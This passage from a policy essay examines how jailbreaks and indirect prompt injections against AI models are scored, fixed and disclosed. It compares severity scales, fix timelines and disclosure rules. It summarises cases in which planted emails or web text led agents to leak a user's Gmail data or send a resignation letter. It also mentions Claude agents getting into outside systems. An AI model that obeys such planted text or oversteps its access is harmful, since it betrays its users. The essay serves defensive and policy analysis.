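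The scale also doesn't suit indirect prompt injection, because Anthropic designed it for users who want help with cyberattacks, and in indirect prompt injection the user is the victim. Planted text that makes an agent forward its user's email gives the attacker no expert hacking knowledge, so it might score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0 even if it worked on a million people.

### Other ways to rate an attack

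For two decades, security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied CVSS and three similar systems to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. The scores hardly varied between kinds of attack, so they would be little help in deciding which to fix first.

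This is probably because CVSS covers factors such as whether an attacker can reach the system over the internet and whether they need special access, which are nearly always the same for a public chatbot. Mansour Bahar and Wazan used three language models to assess the attacks, which may have made the scores more uniform than a panel of human experts would have. But even perfect assessors probably couldn't use those criteria to tell a one-off trick from a universal jailbreak.

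Software security has also moved beyond severity alone. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, looks for lessons in two other systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. SSVC uses a series of questions to help the user decide, for example, whether to fix a flaw immediately or at the next scheduled update. Allodi's study of RuMarket supports looking beyond severity, since the amount of discussion an exploit attracted helped predict whether criminals would use it widely. CJS doesn't directly measure whether people are using a jailbreak, although an assessor could raise the level for that reason.

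0DIN, the Mozilla programme that buys attacks, has a scale that puts much more weight on reuse. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives this formula for a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three quantities are the shares of companies, models and harmful subjects in the test set that the jailbreak works on. Fidelity measures the quality of the results. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five companies' products, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a fidelity of 80%, which gives it a score of 6.95.

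How widely the jailbreak works determines 70% of the score, and more than half of that depends on whether it works across companies and models, which CJS doesn't measure separately. A jailbreak that works perfectly on every model but for only one subject gets 7.0, because 0DIN gives a technique zero on that part of the formula if it can't move between subjects. One that works perfectly for every subject but on only one of ten models gets 6.65. If that model is the only one that can help with a serious cyberattack, the lower-scoring jailbreak is much more dangerous.

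The two scales differ because they suit different buyers. 0DIN deals in attacks on many companies' models, so it makes sense for it to value attacks that carry over from one model to another. A developer deciding whether to wake its engineers at night needs to know how much damage an attack on its own model could do.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS and reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easily they can be used. These criteria closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. Discoverability isn't among the criteria in the article's headline, though it may be part of how easily an attacker can use a jailbreak. If the proposal leaves it out, publishing a jailbreak would no longer raise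 its severity. That would remove the reward for going public, but the rating would not distinguish a jailbreak known to one person from a template that thousands have copied.

### Who decides

A shared severity scale helps only if people trust whoever applies it. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has reported jailbreaks to many of the leading developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and a co-author write that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee any action. An agreed scale could settle some arguments about severity, but it would not oblige a developer to act.

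Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, which would mean a capability gain of zero and a rating of CJS-0. That may well be correct, but Anthropic also wrote the first draft of the scale, ran the tests, and had a product offline. A government that had just ordered a suspension might reasonably want someone else to do the scoring.

During the suspension, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, similarly recommended that the government set up a permanent process to collect jailbreak reports, judge their severity and choose a proportionate response (CNAS, 2026). It also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders were ahead. With such a process, the government might have learned within days that Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit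 demonstration, and might have left Fable 5 online.

Anthropic has since promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test the fixes independently. These promises are voluntary, but they would let the government check the company's claims, which most bug reporters can't do.

### How quickly developers can respond

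In 2024, Alwin Peng and colleagues tested whether developers could do without perfect safeguards if they responded to attacks fast enough. In their paper, *Rapid Response*, a language model writes many variations on a single example of each of several kinds of jailbreak, and the researchers train a classifier to block them. The best version of this method cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks similar to the examples, and by more than 15 for jailbreaks that differed more.

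A 15-fold cut is a good result for a developer that has seen only one copy of an attack. It would reduce a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 4%. The result also suggests that a fix can cover more than a template's exact text if the developer trains on enough variations. But the models in the test are now old, and the researchers chose the attacks, whereas a real attacker who noticed the fix would look for something the classifier had not learned. The method also requires an example of the attack, which the developer may never get if the people using the jailbreak keep quiet.

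OpenAI described a similar routine for its browser agent in December 2025. After its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, the company trained a new version of the agent's model against them, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update. The updated agent warned the user about the planted email that had made the earlier version send a resignation letter. The case shows that OpenAI can fix a whole class of injections, but because the company found these attacks itself, it doesn't show how long an outsider would wait for a fix after reporting one.

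The Fable 5 episode gives a rough estimate of how long a new classifier takes. Anthropic announced one 18 days after the government's order. The case was unusually urgent because the company's best public model was offline, so 18 days is probably about as fast as Anthropic can train, test and agree on a new classifier with the government watching. An emergency filter for one exact text could be ready much sooner, and a fix for a report that nobody considers urgent could take far longer.

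For agents, a few outside finders have published the dates on which they reported an attack and saw it fixed:

- The browser company Brave reported an indirect injection against Comet, a browser agent from the AI company Perplexity, on 25 July 2025. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, but Brave got past it the next day. The attack appeared to be fixed on 13 August, 19 days after the report. After Brave published its account a week later, further tests showed that the fix was still incomplete.
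- The security company Radware reported an attack on ChatGPT's research agent on 18 June 2025. It could make the agent leak data from a user's Gmail account. OpenAI fixed it in early August, about seven weeks later.
- Aim Security reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents, in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, about four months later.

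Brave's experience shows why a single figure for "time to fix" can mislead. Perplexity responded in two days, but an attacker willing to change the attack slightly had at least another two weeks to use it. In the earlier example, the attacker earned $1,500 a day from a template that had cost $10,000. That attacker would have lost $7,000 if the fix had held after two days, but would have been $18,500 ahead after 19 days.

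These three cases can't show how long developers usually take to fix an attack, because finders are more likely to publish an account when the attack is impressive or the developer is slow. All three also date from 2025, when companies had much less practice at fixing agents. Even so, 19 days to four months is a long time for companies that can update every user at once. The delay must come mostly from understanding the attack, finding a fix that doesn't break the product, and testing it.

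Developers don't appear to publish figures such as how many reports they receive, how long they take to fix each one, and how many fixes still hold a month later. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether more severe jailbreaks get faster fixes or whether response times improved between 2025 and 2026. Developers' promises also leave many of these questions unanswered. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. That commits the company to start promptly, but the time it takes to confirm the severity and finish the fix will matter more to an attacker.

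Even the people who find an attack may not know when the developer has fixed it. OpenAI had dealt with the attack Radware reported by early August 2025, but didn't confirm this to Radware until 3 September.

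## Who should be told, when, and how much

A finder who hears nothing from a developer can rerun the attack to see whether it still works. If it fails, they can't tell whether the developer fixed the weakness or only blocked one wording, and they still have to decide whether to publish. People in computer security have argued about that decision for decades, and most hold one of three positions.

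### Three positions

Supporters of immediate publication say that attackers may already know about the flaw, so the people at risk should know too. They also distrust developers to act on private reports. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that companies used to ignore such reports, and began fixing flaws promptly only because publicity made ignoring them damaging. Pliny makes a similar case for publishing jailbreaks, and also claims that the safeguards achieve little.

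In **coordinated disclosure**, the finder reports the flaw privately to the developer and publishes after a fix or on an agreed date, whichever comes first. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the fix arrives in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that people can install the fix. Supporters say this approach gives the developer a fair chance without letting it stall forever.

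One view is that the details of an attack should stay within a trusted group because they help attackers more than anyone else, as hardly anyone outside the developer can fix the product. flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can’t Hack It* describes a clash between machine learning researchers, who publish their methods so that others can check them, and security staff, who tell people only what they need to know. The post argues that an AI company that publishes how it tests its safeguards gives its adversaries a map of them.

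Many people combine these positions. *Towards an Economic Analysis of Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2005) suggested that finders could release exploit code and test cases 90 days after a patch, because academics needed more than the disclosure guidelines of the time gave them.

### The case for a deadline

The argument for a deadline rests on four premises:

- Other people will find the flaw even if the finder stays silent.
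- The developer can fix it in the time allowed.
- The threat of publication makes the developer fix it sooner.
- Defenders need the details.

Giving a developer a deadline and then publishing the details of a flaw rests on four premises. The first is that someone else would find the flaw; otherwise secrecy would protect users without any fix. The second is that the developer can fix it; otherwise publication arms attackers and leaves users exposed. The third is that the threat of publication speeds up the fix; otherwise the deadline achieves little. The fourth is that defenders need the details; otherwise the finder could publish a warning without them. All four are reasonable for most software but shakier for attacks on AI.

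### Will others find it?

For ordinary software, estimates of how many flaws are independently rediscovered range from about 6% a year to more than a fifth of serious flaws. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between software developers, their users and a hacker, and concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for new flaws cheaply. If searching is expensive, disclosure reveals a flaw the hacker probably wouldn't have found alone.

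Keeping an AI jailbreak secret doesn't stop an attacker from finding another that works as well. If finding a universal jailbreak costs only $58, as FAR.AI estimated for Grok 4.5, keeping one secret protects almost nobody, and publishing it does little extra harm. The decision matters far more for a model that is expensive to break, because attackers are less likely to find an equivalent jailbreak themselves.

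In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, only one person used each of the four templates that covered the most scenarios, so a good template can stay exclusive for at least a few weeks. But the researchers searched for similar texts, so they would have missed a rival who found the same weakness and worded the attack differently.

### Can the developer fix it in time?

Whom to tell, when, and how much all depend on what counts as a fix. A developer can block one template within days, and Anthropic needed 18 days for the classifier that brought Fable 5 back, but removing the underlying weakness may be impossible. In The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), Gray Swan's Matt Fredrikson says that safeguards will probably remain a challenge for some time, and that determined people can sometimes get past them with little effort.

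Developers leave some attacks unfixed for longer than any disclosure deadline in common use. Futurism reported that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University had tested a jailbreak discovered more than seven months earlier and found that it still worked on many leading chatbots.

Sometimes a complete fix would be a mistake. During the dispute over Fable 5, Willison quoted an argument that the reported prompts had worked because they were ordinary defensive requests, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability behind them without making the model worse at repairing software. In such a case, the finder and the developer disagree about whether there is a flaw at all, and a deadline is no use if the developer should leave the behaviour alone.

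A deadline also does nothing for people who run their own copies of an open model, because the developer can't patch those copies.

### What economists say about the best deadline

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) worked out how long a developer's protected period should last before a vulnerability is made public. In their model, a public body such as CERT/CC sets the period, and the developer then decides when to release a patch. A quick patch costs the developer more, while users bear most of the harm from a slow one. The developer therefore usually takes longer than is best overall, and the public body can shorten the period to get the patch released sooner.

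A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a fix in t days costs the developer $3.6 million ÷ t. Until the fix arrives, users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public. The developer bears a quarter of those losses, perhaps because some customers leave. It picks the day that minimises:

cost of the fix + ¼ × users' losses

| Deadline | Day the fix arrives | Users' losses | Cost of the fix | Total |
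|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | $120,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| 60 days | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | 38 | $109,000 | $95,000 | $204,000 |
| Immediate publication | 38 | $379,000 | $95,000 | $474,000 |

Without a deadline, the developer waits until day 120, because until then each day of delay saves it more than the $250 it loses. With a 60-day deadline, it delivers on day 60, because one more day would cost it $2,500 and save at most $1,000. A 30-day deadline is too short, because missing it by eight days is cheaper for the developer than meeting it, and the total cost is higher than with no deadline.

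These numbers hold only if the fix ends the losses. Suppose instead that it stops 90% of attacks, as a fix for an AI model might. If the attack is public, users still lose $1,000 a day after the fix, as much as they lost when the attack was secret and unfixed. If the details stay secret, users lose $100 a day. Finders who expect a partial fix therefore have a good reason to publish less, even after the deadline.

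Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch, and that the period should be shorter when some users can protect themselves without a patch. For AI, this suggests a shorter period for indirect injections, which users can partly guard against, than for jailbreaks.

### Does the threat of publication help?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested this on records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws. They found that disclosure made developers 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Developers fixed severe flaws faster and flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled more slowly. The effect is nearly the same in the journal version, *An empirical analysis of software vendors' Patch release behavior* (2010),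 where disclosure makes the chance of a patch on any given day almost two and a half times as high.

A gain of 29 days is large, but attackers read the same publications. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* that disclosure also increased the frequency of attacks. If publication cuts the time to a fix from 60 days to 31, then by the rule of thumb from the section on sharing, which multiplies attackers by days, total attacks fall only if the number of attackers grows by less than about 94%.

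The effect on developers is also less certain than it appears from the figures. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted Arora and colleagues' raw data from 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes developers fix flaws faster. Finders may tend to report the worst flaws privately, and developers fix the worst flaws first. A simple comparison would then make private reports look more effective than they are, which is why Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity. But such adjustments can be incomplete, and the 29-day figure is an estimate from old, observational data.

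Publishing a working exploit may help less than publishing a description. Kenna Security (2020), which sells tools for managing software flaws, analysed 473 flaws that attackers had used and reported that releasing exploits before a patch did not make companies fix the flaws faster.

Legislation can put pressure on developers, as publicity does. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that developers patched faster under legislative pressure. The Fable 5 episode, in which a government order gave Anthropic a strong reason to hurry, is consistent with that finding.

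Nobody has repeated these studies for AI. The threat of publication may well be weaker for jailbreaks, because people publish so many of them that one more hardly embarrasses anyone. A planted email that gets an agent to empty a customer's account would be much worse publicity.

### Who needs the details?

With ordinary software, administrators can use the details of a flaw to check whether their systems are exposed and to block attacks until they install the patch. With a hosted AI model, the developer does nearly all the repair work. Other people can still help, but most of them don't need to see the attack to do so.

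| Who | What they can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the affected model | Train a classifier or retrain the model | The full text and the results it produced |
| Other developers | Test their own models | The full text |
| Companies that deploy agents | Remove an ability or change models | The affected products and the abilities the attack uses |
| Users | Log the agent out of sensitive accounts | A warning and the affected products |
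| Independent researchers | Check that the fix works and study the weakness | The full text, perhaps later or on request |

The premise is true of developers and researchers and mostly false of everyone else. Finders can publish a warning immediately and share the attack text only with the much smaller group who can use it. But outsiders then have to take the warning on trust, and a company deciding whether to switch off its agent might reasonably want some proof.

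### A contest that shared its data in tiers

After their contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave different groups different amounts of the data. The British and American government institutes received everything. Each partner company received the attacks on its own models and on open models. The public received the testing software and only the 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. The researchers also offer to run the full set of tests on request.

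This follows the table above fairly closely, except for the second row. A company didn't receive the attacks on its competitors' closed models, including the ones most likely to work on its own models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best, yet under this arrangement only Anthropic and the governments would have received them. Perhaps the companies would not have taken part if their rivals could see how their models failed. The institutes could pass on a warning, but the paper doesn't say they will.

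It's also unclear who counted as a partner. The paper names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta among the companies that helped design the scenarios, but not Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to attack.

The choice of which attacks to publish protected users of closed models while making 95 working attacks on Qwen public. That is defensible, since Qwen was already easy to attack and researchers need some real examples. But the people running Qwen bore the risk without having agreed to it.

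### One notice to many companies

In *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), CERT/CC tried to apply ordinary coordinated disclosure to attacks that affect a whole industry. Two people had each reported a jailbreak that worked on several companies' products with almost the same wording. One jailbreak, which its finder called Inception, affected products from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

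CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its notice on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days' warning, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The record of notifications has no entry for Microsoft. The published notice outlines both techniques but omits the prompts.

According to the notice, various companies made statements and changed their services, but it includes a statement from only one of the seven companies notified, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the reported problem a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's design, and said it would keep improving its protections. The notice lists DeepSeek's product as affected by Inception in one place and as "Not Affected" in another.

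CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, which may explain why the companies said so little. The companies may also have fixed the problem without announcing it. Coordinated disclosure usually produces a public list of who has fixed what, but this one doesn't show whether any particular service is safe.

### Reports without an answer

David Kuszmar, who found Inception, has since complained that Anthropic stopped answering. He had described his work in a July 2026 article for IEEE Spectrum. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) summarises the article as a call for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale research into language model safety.

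iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article of 5 December, reports the complaint. Of seven jailbreaks Kuszmar had found, two worked on Claude. He reported them to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts worked. He says that even a basic blocklist should have caught them, and that Anthropic didn't reply to his reports.

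If that is right, the attack still worked more than a year and a half after CERT/CC first notified Anthropic. The company may never have fixed it properly, or may have lost the fix when it replaced the model. Developers of ordinary software guard against this by rerunning old attacks on each new version, and AI developers could do the same with little effort. But this is one person's account of a test on a jailbreak that CERT/CC considered minor. Kuszmar also links the silence to incidents in which Claude agents got into outside systems. That link is weaker, because an agent that goes wrong during a task is a different problem from a user who deliberately jailbreaks a chatbot.

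ClawdBytes (2026), a much less established source, makes a similar complaint about a different flaw. It says the person who found it tried four of Anthropic's channels in the first week after reporting the flaw in February 2026 and got a reply from only one. Two messages arrived on 27 February, sixteen minutes apart. The first called the report "feedback and thoughtful suggestions", and the second forwarded it to a security team. Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April, 58 days after the report, allegedly with the flaw still in it.

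Two complaints about one company don't show how it treats most reports. A developer that receives thousands of reports, many of them worthless, will sometimes misclassify a good one as a suggestion. But someone who reports a flaw and gets no answer has few options apart from publishing it, so a company that ignores reports makes immediate publication more attractive.

### Withholding a jailbreak

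In June 2026, Pliny published a result soon after the launch of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the company said a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but did not publish it.

Withholding the jailbreak kept imitators from simply copying it, but also kept anyone from checking the claim. The public learned only that a person with a good record of breaking models said they had broken another one. A finder could post a hash of the text, as Miller did with his software exploit, to prove later that they had it in July. But a hash doesn't show that the jailbreak works. A better solution would be to let a third party such as the UK AI Security Institute test the jailbreak and publish only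 the result, though finders who distrust both companies and governments may not want to do that.

### How the PHP secret got out

When many companies share a flaw, they usually agree to an embargo, a promise to keep quiet until everyone can release a fix together. A leak in October 2026 showed how easily this breaks down. It involved flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, that let an attacker run code on a server without a password. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, gives the sequence:

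- **11 August:** The security company Calif, working in an OpenAI programme, reported the first flaw. Another company, Wiz, sent a report on 24 August.
- **18 September:** OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake and described more ways to attack it.
- **20 October:** The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked. PHP's maintainers announced that a fix was coming and moved it forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif posted a video of a working attack by mistake.
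- **21 October:** Chainguard, which distributes software and had received the fix under embargo, released it more than six hours before the agreed time.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he decided on the early release because attackers were already using exploits. The PHP Foundation said it had found no working public exploit and called the release a unilateral break of the embargo. Lorenc stood by his decision but apologised for the extra stress on the maintainers. SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there was no sign of mass exploitation.

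Each extra party makes a leak more likely. If each party has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five parties and 64% with fifty. Moussouris worked on a similar effort in 2008, after Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates web addresses into numbers. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public, but the details still came out by accident 13 days after the patches.

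The most worrying part of the PHP case is that a hint was enough for others to find the flaws. Lorenc told The Register that after one of the researchers mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, his team used a leading AI model to find the same flaws that night. This makes it riskier to publish a warning while holding back the details. Since 2025, for example, Project Zero has named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. That was fairly safe when an expert needed several months to find the flaw again.

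Unlike in this case, a developer that hosts its own AI model needs no distributors to release a fix, and the fix reveals little to attackers, so the way Chainguard broke the embargo is less of a threat. But a leaked jailbreak template is complete, and anyone can paste it in, whereas Lorenc's team had only a hint and needed a night's work by skilled people.

The dispute over whether attackers were already using the flaw would also be harder to settle. Many disclosure policies, including Project Zero's, allow earlier publication if they were. Outside companies can watch their own networks for attacks on ordinary software, but most of the evidence of attacks on a hosted model is in the developer's logs. The finder therefore has to rely on the developer for the evidence that would justify publishing sooner.

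### Protecting people who report

Researchers who test a product without permission may be breaking the law or the product's terms of use. In *Bugs in the Market* (2016), Kesan and Hayes complained that governments hoarded undisclosed flaws while letting software companies sue researchers who planned to demonstrate flaws at conferences. They compared security research to vaccination, in which controlled exposure to something harmful makes people safer. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and because the policy concerns security, it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice.

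AI researchers are more likely to lose an account than to be sued. Developers ban people who keep trying to get past their safeguards, and a researcher's attempts look just like an attacker's. If each blocked attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban, as in an earlier example, a researcher who runs a small study with 60 blocked attempts has about a 95% chance of losing the account.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues from software security, machine learning, law and policy, proposes three changes to how flaws in AI systems are reported and handled. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules while testing. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules, which is known as a safe harbour. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected by the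 flaw, because jailbreaks often work on several companies' models.

The form is the easiest of these to adopt, and it might have kept the report that ClawdBytes describes from being filed as a suggestion. A safe harbour is harder because it binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher who tests one jailbreak on eight companies' products needs a promise from each. Companies also worry that criminals will pose as researchers, but the rules could require researchers to report attacks promptly, which a criminal is unlikely to do.

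A shared system would let companies see attacks on their rivals' models, which the contest didn't share with them. But it would also hold working attacks against many products in one place, making it a target for thieves. Each additional recipient would also add to the risk of a leak, as the PHP case shows. One compromise would be to send every developer a description of each attack, but send the text of the attack only to those whose models a trusted tester had found vulnerable.

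The European Union has gone further than most governments in protecting researchers. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit not to retaliate against independent evaluators they give access to under the code, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. A company can delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless publishing would materially increase a serious risk. Perplexity's 19-day fix would have met that limit. OpenAI's seven weeks for the Radware attack would have just missed it, and Microsoft's four months for EchoLeak would have far exceeded it. However, the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign. It also protects someone like Kuszmar only if the company has accepted them as an evaluator.

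### Sharing between companies

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement puts the trusted-group position into practice. A company that finds a jailbreak of its own model can warn its competitors, who can test their models against it before anyone publishes it.

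The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the eight companies whose products Inception affected, five belonged to the group and three (DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X) did not. Attacks that beat a strong model often work on weaker ones, so companies outside the group may need the warnings more than its members do. Including them would mean trusting more people with working attacks, including people in countries whose governments might use those attacks.

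Outsiders can't see how much the members share under the agreement, or how soon. Companies have some reason to hold back, because a report that their model failed could reach customers or regulators. The suspension of Fable 5, which followed a report by another member's researchers, gave them another reason. A company that expects another such suspension may be less willing to put what it finds in writing.

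### Telling governments

A US order of 2 June 2026 provides for a clearinghouse, a central body that collects reports and passes them to people who can act on them. In principle, it could do what Longpre and colleagues wanted from a shared system. But later that month the Center for a New American Security was still calling for a permanent government process for jailbreak reports, which suggests the clearinghouse was not yet doing this job.

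Any government clearinghouse also has a conflict of interest, because government agencies buy exploits to use them. A finder who reports a way to take control of other people's AI agents has to trust the government to pass it to the developers and not keep it for its spies. Written rules on how quickly the clearinghouse must inform developers would help.

In the European Union, the AI Act makes developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines for a first report:

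| What happened | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These duties begin when harm has occurred. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that nobody has misused, the company generally has no incident to report, however dangerous the jailbreak is.

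The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to covering attack templates. From 11 September 2026, it requires makers of software and connected devices to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The law was written for products that people buy and install, so it covers online services only in part. A company could also argue, as DeepSeek did to CERT/CC, that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability in its product. That argument would be harder to make about an injection that causes an installed email assistant to leak its owner's messages.

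Under both laws, reports go to public authorities, and neither law gives other AI developers a right to see the attack. If a template works on five companies' agents and only one company notices, that company could report it promptly while the other four keep running agents that are vulnerable to it.
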